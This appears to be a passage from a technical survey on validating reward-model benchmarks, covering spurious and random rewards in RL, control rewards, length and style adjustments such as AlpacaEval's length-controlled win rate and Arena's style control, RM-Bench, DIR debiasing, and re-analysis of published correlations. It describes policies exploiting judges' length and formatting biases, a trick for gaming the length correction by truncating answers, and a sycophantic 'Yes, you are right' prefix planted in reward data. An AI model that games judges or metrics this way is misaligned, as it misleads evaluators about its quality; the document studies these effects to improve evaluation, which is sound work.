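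Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after their models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

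Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As training on wrong answers progressed, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text, including the problems, became less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this divergence. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in its middle layers. They also found a small gain on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench. They attribute it to better formatting and the use of existing abilities, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

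Part of the gain may come from underestimating the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and some trained models scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, apparently in percentage points, which is close to the gain from coin-toss rewards.

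Contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on synthetic word problems, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its training. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved only with correct rewards, and still later ones sometimes improved with random rewards too.

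Chen and colleagues proposed that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong responses for those rewards to reinforce. To test whether this fully explains the benefit, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same two sets of stored responses, with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average from one set and 4.5 from the other, while the earlier one gained 2.9 and 0.6. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the model being trained. Mao and colleagues argue that later checkpoints have abilities they don't yet use reliably, and that even uninformative training can sometimes bring these out.

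The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, random tokens replaced the maths questions. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%.

The evidence for contamination in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is strong, but newer results make it unlikely that contamination is the full explanation. Clipping is the least settled of the four explanations. Random rewards also don't always help. Gupta and Joshi describe code generation experiments in which a reward with no net information about correctness produced no learning, as simple theory predicts.

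### What a random gain does to a validation correlation

If training adds 20 points to every policy's maths score whatever the reward, the validation correlation doesn't change. However, the gain makes weak reward models look useful when researchers compare the policies trained with them to the untrained policy, and it can bring scores closer to the maximum.

Differences in how strongly reward models trigger the gain can distort the correlation itself. Shao and colleagues rewarded every response containing the word "python". This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models at least as much as the Python opening had, but did little for other models. A reward model that favoured code for reasons unrelated to quality would therefore look good at maths if the policy were Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the benchmark's preferred responses also contained more code, the benchmark and the downstream evaluation would share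 a bias towards code.

### Choosing and running controls

The right control depends on what the outcome measure could mistake for quality and on how the study uses the reward models.

| Outcome measure | Controls for RLHF | Controls for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes or a model judge | Length up to a target; a coin toss | The longest response; the one with most markdown |
| Maths with answer extraction | A coin toss; any boxed answer | A boxed response; the longest and the shortest |
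| Code with unit tests | A coin toss; length in both directions | The longest and the shortest response |

Assigning rewards by coin toss is most useful for RLHF, because training can change a policy even when the reward is uninformative. The equivalent in DPO is to choose the preferred response in each pair at random. In best-of-N sampling, random selection reproduces the policy's average score, apart from noise, so it serves as the baseline and can't reveal a bias.

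Everything except the reward should match the runs with real reward models, including the starting policy, prompts, number of updates and drift penalty. The penalty matters, given how much it changed Singhal and colleagues' results. For a length control, a sensible target is the average response length of policies trained with the real reward models. The team should also measure the starting policy with the prompt and answer format that suit it best, so that formatting fixes don't count as gains.

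One control run isn't enough because results can vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues' later checkpoint began at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run on one set of responses, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. From a single run, a team could have concluded either that the outcome measure had failed badly or that it had no problem. Teams should report the average and spread of several runs for both the control and the real reward models.

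A simple summary is the control's gain as a share of the real reward model's gain:

$$c = \frac{S_{\mathrm{control}} - S_0}{S_{\mathrm{RM}} - S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting policy's score. A value of $c$ near 0 means the control gained almost nothing, and a value near 1 means it did as well as the reward model. For Singhal and colleagues' length reward, $c$ is 0.75 on WebGPT, 1.13 on Stack and 1.08 on RLCD. The ratio becomes unstable when the reward model's own gain is small, so the gap in points should appear beside it.

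In this invented example, a team adds two controls to a study of three reward models. The judge compares each policy with the starting policy on 500 prompts.

| Reward | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Judge win rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 50 | 50 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Length | 60 | 58 | 49 |
| Reward model A | 61 | 57 | 50 |
| Reward model B | 66 | 60 | 54 |
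| Reward model C | 71 | 64 | 58 |

On the judge's scores, all three reward models look useful compared with the coin toss. A does no better than length, and B beats length by two points, which is less than one standard error of the difference. The share $c$ is 1.14 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.57 for C. Length also scores well above chance on both the benchmark and the judge, as would happen if they shared a bias. The maths results are better evidence for the benchmark than the judge's scores are, because length brings no gain on maths and B and C still beat A, in the same order as on the benchmark.

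C's six-point lead over the length-trained policy is about 1.9 standard errors. Having the judge compare the two policies' answers directly is a more sensitive test. If C wins 64% of comparisons with the starting policy and the length-trained policy wins 58%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that C will win about 56% of direct comparisons. On 500 prompts, that would be about 2.8 standard errors above 50%.

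### The limits of a pass

A control reward tests only the features it contains. A judge that gives no credit for length may still favour assertive or flattering answers, and a coin-toss reward wouldn't expose that preference. Separate controls can cover features a program can count, such as headings or the word "python", but tone is harder to score with a formula.

A measure can also give the control a low score and still be useless for ranking real reward models. One PPE test checks how well a reward model ranks language models as voters do. NaiveVerbosityModel did far worse on this test than all nine reward models, yet the test barely predicted Arena scores. Telling a real reward model from a formula is easy, just as it is easy to spot a reward model trained on flipped preferences.

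A pass also applies only to the setting in which the measure was tested. An outcome measure that passes the random-reward control with OLMo 2 may fail it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and one that passes with best-of-N may fail after PPO. A team that changes its policy, training method or judge has to run the controls again.

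## Adjusting for length and style

A control reward can show that an outcome measure gives credit for length, but it doesn't correct the scores. Researchers usually do that with a regression, estimating how much length or formatting affects the verdicts and then calculating what the scores would be without that effect. Whether the adjusted scores are better evidence depends on how much of the style was irrelevant to quality, and on whether the researchers also adjusted the benchmark.

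### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For a policy $m$ and a baseline $b$, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

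The first term is the difference in overall strength. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers to prompt $x$, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length on this policy's chances. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values determine how much that difficulty affects the result.

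The second step sets the length term to zero and averages over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \mathrm{mean}_x\; \sigma\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

This invented example omits the difficulty term. Policies A and B both win 65% of the time when their answer is longer than the baseline's and 45% when it is shorter. The tanh term is 0.5 for every longer answer and −0.5 for every shorter one. A's answer is longer than the baseline's on 75% of prompts, and B's is longer on 25%.

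| Policy | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 55 |

The log-odds of winning are 0.62 for longer answers and −0.20 for shorter ones. Their midpoint, 0.21, is the strength term, and $\sigma(0.21)$ is 55%. Their difference, 0.82, is $\phi_m$. The ten-point gap between A and B disappears because it came entirely from how often each wrote the longer answer.

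But the verdicts would look the same if the judge had no length bias and both policies wrote more on prompts where they had more to contribute. A's ten-point lead would then be real, and the adjustment would remove it.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be concise or verbose. With GPT-4-1106-Preview as both policy and baseline, the raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the adjusted rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment helped less for Claude 2.1, narrowing its range from 15 points to 12, perhaps partly because its verbose answers were more useful.

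The adjustment can remove a large gap between two models. One policy on the leaderboard was a Mistral model trained with DPO on preference labels from the reward model PairRM, with best-of-16 sampling on top. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its answers were more than twice as long. After adjustment, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

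Across 38 models, the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though Dubois and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the increase. Arena's voters also like long answers, so removing that bias from AlpacaEval alone would normally lower the correlation. The increase suggests that the judge favored long answers more than the voters did. The open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the ranking, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

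The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut all of a model's answers to a few characters except the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still about three times the raw one.

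### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to human votes, adding a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

Each $f_k$ is the number of tokens, markdown headers, bold passages or lists in one answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. The function norm then rescales each feature so the coefficients $\beta_k$ are comparable. The adjusted score is $\theta$, the model's strength with the style terms held equal.

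Arena's method uses one set of coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's estimates a separate length effect for each policy. Arena's coefficient for length was by far the largest, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If Arena's normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against an answer from an equally good model. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, almost the whole range between the best and worst policies in PPE.

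The coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Rankings also depend on which features are included. Claude 3 Opus was 16th on the raw leaderboard, 14th after adjustment for length, 8th after adjustment for markdown and 10th after both. With both adjustments, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

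LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. LMArena notes that the analysis is still observational and that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. Neither version adjusts for the assertive tone that made annotators miss factual errors in Hosking's experiment, so that tone can still raise a model's adjusted score.

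### What adjustment changed in PPE

Frick and colleagues applied style control, with length and markdown features, to the votes on the nine policies they had trained with different reward models.

| Reward model used in training | Raw Arena score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1197 |
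| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (base model) | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1170 |

The top five kept their order, and the best policy's lead over the base model shrank from 38 points to 32. All nine trained policies lost between 2 and 7 points, while the three untrained models changed by at most one point. DPO probably made the responses somewhat longer or more heavily formatted whichever reward model chose the pairs.

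These results make it unlikely that length and markdown explain most of the differences between the policies. Voters may still have favoured some policies for their tone, confidence or agreement with the user.

Adjusting for length and style slightly lowered PPE's correlations for human votes and left those for checkable answers unchanged. A rough check with the published scores gives a similar pattern. The correlation with hard-prompt accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.66, and the correlation with mean accuracy on checkable answers falls from 0.60 to 0.58.

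The difference between those two changes is too small to support a strong conclusion. Across the nine reward models, the raw and adjusted scores correlate at 0.997, so their correlations with any other measure can't differ by more than about 0.08. In this cohort, even if a benchmark depended heavily on style, its correlation would have dropped little after the adjustment.

### Crossing style with correctness

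*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from content in the design of the benchmark, whereas regression tries to separate them afterwards. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response has three versions. The original is detailed and uses markdown. GPT-4o strips the markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarises that to make a concise one.

The two responses usually come from the same model. For maths and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right answer and one wrong one. For chat, they induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a response, and people checked both versions. In the safety part, though, an uncensored Llama model wrote most of the harmful responses.

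Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine cells.

| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that rewarded only elaborateness would score 100% on the easy cells, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. The hard cells would therefore reveal the bias, while an ordinary benchmark made up mostly of easy cells would rank the model near the top.

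| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork has the best average of the nearly 40 reward models tested, but it scores below chance on the hard cells, where the correct answer is the plainer one. On maths, its hard accuracy is only 28.4%. SOLAR prefers plainer answers and does better on these cells. The gap between easy and hard accuracy measures style bias better than hard accuracy alone, since a weak reward model with no style preference would also do badly on the hard cells.

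The InternLM2 7B reward model has a gap of 40 points between easy and hard, and the 20B model has a gap of 32. Arena voters preferred the policy trained with the 7B model by 31 points. The lead is still 31 points after style control for length and markdown, so if style explains it, some other aspect of style must be responsible.

RM-Bench doesn't perfectly separate length and style from correctness. In the chat part, detailed incorrect responses average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, so a reward model that prefers shorter answers has a slight advantage even in the normal cells. Summarising a response also removes content. The concise correct chat responses average 40 tokens, and a hard item may pair one of them with an answer ten times as long that contains a factual error. Liu and colleagues always count the short answer as better. That is sensible for factual questions, but less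 obviously right when a user wants a full explanation.

### Adjusting one side or both

A researcher who suspects that a benchmark and an outcome measure share a bias may want to remove it from both. In the model introduced earlier, $q$ is a reward model's effect on quality and $s$ is its push towards a style. If the benchmark and the outcome measure both equal $q + s$, removing $s$ from each leaves $q$.

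| | Raw outcome ($q + s$) | Adjusted outcome ($q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark ($q + s$) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Adjusted benchmark ($q$) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Adjusting both the benchmark scores and the downstream results gives a correlation of 1.00. This shows only that the benchmark would be excellent if its makers published adjusted scores. Developers will use the scores as published, and style still accounts for half the variance in those.

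Adjusting the outcome alone gives 0.71, which is the published benchmark's correlation with quality in this model. The difference is larger for a worse benchmark. If its scores equal $0.1q + s$, so that about 99% of the variance is style, adjusting both sides still gives 1.00, while adjusting only the outcome gives 0.10.

Statisticians call the two-sided version a partial correlation and the one-sided version a semipartial correlation. The one-sided version is suited to deciding whether to trust a benchmark as it stands. PPE's adjusted comparison is one-sided because Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores but not the benchmark's accuracies. The two-sided version is appropriate only if the benchmark's makers publish adjusted scores and expect developers to use them.

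The table's bottom-left cell can also mislead. Someone who cleans up a benchmark but checks it against a raw outcome measure will see the correlation fall from 1.00 to 0.71, and may conclude that the clean-up made the benchmark worse.

### When length carries content

These adjustments assume that style is irrelevant to quality, but LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and can also make it better.

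The same problem arises across reward models if $q$ and $s$ have a positive correlation $\rho$. If a researcher regresses the policies' scores on their style and keeps the remainder, an outcome of $q + s$ becomes $q - \rho s$. The table shows how well each version of the outcome tracks true quality.

| ρ | Raw outcome with quality | Adjusted outcome with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
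| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Above 0.5, the adjustment makes the outcome measure worse because it also removes differences in quality that correlate with style. AlpacaEval and Arena avoid some of this by estimating the style effect from individual answers instead of policy averages. Their adjustments still remove some real differences in quality if longer answers to the same prompt tend to be better.

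*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret an adjusted score. The researchers used DPO to train 8-billion-parameter Tulu policies on pairs of responses from two small Qwen models. One set of labels always preferred the larger model's response. The other set came from GPT-4o, which agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The two policies had similar averages over eleven tests, 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels, but the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did noticeably worse on AlpacaEval 2.

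Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely reason. GPT-4o probably favoured longer responses when labelling, the policy learned to write about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 then penalised the extra length.

That may be right, but a longer answer doesn't by itself lower a length-controlled win rate. The correction is meant to remove only the credit the judge gave for length, so two equally good policies should score the same. If the longer one finishes behind, either its answers are worse at equal length or the correction removes too much. The extra 200 characters are only about a tenth of the average length of the baseline's answers. Comparing the two policies' raw win rates would help distinguish these explanations. If the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels led before the correction and trailed after it, the correction reversed the ranking. If it trailed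 both before and after, it was probably worse at this test.

### Reward models trained to ignore length

Researchers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DIR, which trains a small classifier to predict from the reward model's internal representation which of two responses is longer. It then trains the reward model to rank the pairs correctly while making that prediction harder.

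DIR modestly reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench's responses, from 0.53 with ordinary training to 0.47. Li and colleagues then tested policies trained with the DIR reward model under PPO, comparing DIR with other methods, including a crude length penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every token. The table gives average accuracy on nine checkable tasks for two starting policies.

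| Reward used in PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's baseline | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| InfoRM (another debiasing method) | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

The length penalty finished behind InfoRM with one starting policy and ahead of it with the other. With the first policy, accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, presumably because the penalty discouraged writing out the steps that lead to a right answer. With the second, accuracy rose by more than two points. A fixed penalty per token evidently removes padding from some policies and reasoning from others.

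DIR's lead on the first policy depends largely on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on that task rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, and without it the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so a change in how it phrased or formatted its answers is a more plausible cause. The gains on the second policy are spread more evenly across tasks.

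The raw model-judge results are easier to interpret than adjusted ones would be. On Arena-Hard, with a Qwen3 model as judge and no length control, the DIR policy trained from Llama-3.1 beat the baseline 54.3% of the time, with answers averaging 679 tokens against the baseline's 754. A judge bias towards long answers would have worked against DIR, so length can't explain the win. Li and colleagues report that DIR could also produce preferred policies on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but the raw result doesn't require assuming how much of an answer's length is padding.

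Adding DIR to DPO instead raised the policy's raw win rate against the base model from 44.1% to 49.1%. DIR's answers were slightly shorter than ordinary DPO's, so length doesn't explain this improvement either. It is less clear whether the DIR policy is better than the base model. If the base model's answers were again about 70 tokens longer, a length adjustment could push 49.1% above 50%, and the conclusion would depend on the adjustment.

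In one of two further experiments on other kinds of style, Li and colleagues added a small number of misleading pairs to a clean training set. In 0.7% of all pairs, the preferred response differed from the other only in its bold formatting, and in another 1.4% it differed only in being a list. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both close to 50%. A few training pairs in every hundred could therefore make two reward models differ sharply in how strongly they favor formatting, and this kind of variation can inflate a validation correlation.

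In the other experiment, they added "Yes, you are right" to the start of some training responses, more often the preferred ones, and then tested reward models on pairs where only the worse response began that way. With the prefix in 40% of the data, an ordinary reward model was right 82.6% of the time and DIR 88.6%, though DIR had the advantage of being given the phrase to ignore. Neither AlpacaEval's length control nor Arena's original style control would have removed the prefix's effect, because it adds almost no length and no markdown.

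## Judging a published validation claim

Papers on reward model benchmarks tend to sum up their validation in one correlation. Few readers can repeat the experiment, but a paper's own tables often contain enough to test the claim. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Which reward models did the researchers test, and do they resemble the ones a developer would choose among?
2. What was the outcome measure, and who or what scored it?
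3. What did the benchmark and the outcome measure share?
4. Which reward models produce the correlation, and what is left without them?
5. Which statistic did the paper report, and would another lead to the same conclusion?

Answering the fourth question requires a score for every reward model. Malik and colleagues published these scores for their PPO experiment with RewardBench 2 but didn't report a correlation, so the correlations below are new calculations from their data.

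### RewardBench 2 and PPO

Each of the 17 policies started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and was trained with a different reward model. A policy's score is its average on nine tests from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. Malik and colleagues left out two others, HumanEval because it duplicates HumanEval+ and DROP because of problems extracting answers. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint across several training settings. This inflates every score a little, which matters mainly if some reward models got more attempts than others.

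All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to implement otherwise. None of them is based on Qwen.

| No. | Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 64.9 | 59.9 |
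| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped preferences | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped preferences | 22.1 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 |
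| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 |

Reward models 1 to 12 share the policy's lineage, and their training data includes the source of the PPO prompts. Models 13 to 15 have a different lineage, and models 16 and 17 were trained only on Skywork data.

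| Reward models included | Number | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Matched | 12 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Matched, without the flipped ones | 9 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Mismatched | 5 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| All, without the flipped ones | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 |

A paper could have reported any of these rows as the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results. Each supports a different conclusion.

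The correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models comes mostly from number 12. A Pearson correlation multiplies each reward model's distance from the average benchmark score by its distance from the average outcome, then adds up the products. Number 12 is 50.5 points below average on the benchmark and 19.1 below on PPO, so its product is 966, which is 86% of the total of 1,118. Without number 12, the correlation is 0.21. The Spearman coefficient, which limits the influence of an extreme case, is close to zero even with number 12 included.

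Number 12 is also a reward model that nobody would use, because it scored 6.1 on a benchmark where random guessing scores about 25, and it left the policy 16 points worse than it started.

Among the 12 matched reward models, the correlation doesn't depend on a single case. It stays at 0.88 without number 12, falls to 0.65 without numbers 11 and 12, and turns negative only when number 10 is removed too. Training on flipped preferences was a sensible control, because it shows that the benchmark and the PPO pipeline both detect a large difference in quality and rank the three bad reward models in the same order. The 0.88 is good evidence that a very low benchmark score is a warning, but it doesn't help in choosing between scores of 55 and 68.

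For the nine decent matched reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.26 runs from about −0.79 to 0.49, which is compatible with either a moderately useful benchmark or a useless one. It matters more that there was little variation to predict, since all nine policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward models 4 and 7 even have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their PPO results differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the full range.

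Malik and colleagues' group had trained a policy with DPO on the same Tulu data, and it scored 60.3. All nine reward models may have reached the limit of what this data could deliver on these tests. A developer in this position loses very little by choosing the wrong reward model, and the experiment can't show whether the benchmark would help when the choice matters more.

The correlation of −0.94 among the five mismatched reward models doesn't prove that higher benchmark scores cause harm, because the group mixes two kinds of mismatch. The three Llama reward models, which are mismatched in lineage, have higher benchmark scores and lower PPO results than the two trained only on Skywork data, which are mismatched in prompts. The difference between these two kinds accounts for about 78% of the negative covariance. The data fit a simpler explanation, in which a mismatch in lineage lowers PPO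 results more than a mismatch in prompts, and a few extra benchmark points don't make up for either.

In the row for the 14 reward models without flipped preferences, the correlation is −0.72. This row is the closest to what a developer faces when downloading a reward model from the top of a leaderboard. The sign has reversed because the mismatched reward models have most of the highest benchmark scores and all of the lowest PPO results. Whether a reward model is matched alone accounts for 81% of the variance in PPO results among these 14.

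That figure also needs to be tested on new runs, because Malik and colleagues seem to have identified the effect of mismatch in these same runs, and splitting 17 points into groups after seeing them can produce striking correlations. They did confirm that the gap remained with a second setting of the drift penalty. They conclude only that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results.

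### The same policies, other benchmarks

Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, so we can ask which benchmark "predicts PPO best".

| Benchmark | Correlation with PPO result, all 17 | Nine decent matched ones |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.32 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.78 | −0.44 |
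| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

In the middle column, RewardBench 2 is the worst of the five benchmarks, and its predecessor does better. PPE could honestly report its 0.89. But these differences reflect how low each benchmark ranks the reward models trained on flipped preferences and how high it ranks the mismatched ones. Among the nine reward models a developer might reasonably choose between, none of the correlations reaches the value of about 0.67 needed to distinguish it from zero with nine points.

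Papers that introduce a benchmark often include comparisons like the one in the middle column. These comparisons are fair only if the sample of reward models suits how the benchmark will be used, and a few deliberately bad models in the sample can determine which benchmark comes out ahead.

### Four reward models and twelve points

Liu and colleagues validated RM-Bench on an even smaller sample. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series and the four policies trained with them using PPO. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset.

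They first tested whether reward models that resist style produce policies that also resist it. They compared each reward model's accuracy on the hard chat items, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, with the change in its policy's Arena-Hard score after style control, and report that the two rose together. The benchmark and the outcome measure both define style by length and markdown. That is legitimate for a claim about those features, but the result can't be extended to tone. The main problem is that they tested only four policies, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

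The second analysis covers maths, code and safety, with two tests for each. It gives a Pearson correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Those p-values match a sample of 12 points, which suggests that Liu and colleagues counted each of the four reward models once in each of the three areas.

Twelve independent points would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.85 for the correlation. These points aren't independent, because a reward model with unusually good training data may do well in all three areas. Four independent points with the same correlation would give an interval from −0.87 to 0.99, which excludes almost nothing. The right interval is somewhere between these two. The advantage over RewardBench is also less than one standard error if we treat the two correlations as coming from separate samples of 12.

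Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for maths and safety, but for code they used normal accuracy, which compares responses written in the same style. Their reason, that code responses usually share a markdown format, is reasonable. But RM-Bench has four accuracy measures (easy, normal, hard and average), so there were 64 ways to assign one to each area. Results for the other combinations would show how much the result depended on this choice.

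The prompts overlap too. Some of the benchmark's safety prompts come from XSTest, which is also one of the two safety tests for the policies. The code prompts come from HumanEvalPack, which extends the same HumanEval problems as HumanEval+. In maths, the benchmark draws on MATH and the policies are tested on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, so the problems differ even though the subject is the same. The maths comparison is therefore the cleanest of the three and would be worth reporting separately.

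The abstract says RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy performance, but the body of the paper describes the same result as a "moderate positive correlation trending toward significance". The second description is more accurate, though it still overstates the evidence from four reward models.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

*R-Align* proposes a different way of scoring generative reward models, which explain their verdicts. A reward model can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, for example by preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. The paper calls this spurious correctness and defines a stricter score:

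$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with a bad rationale})$$

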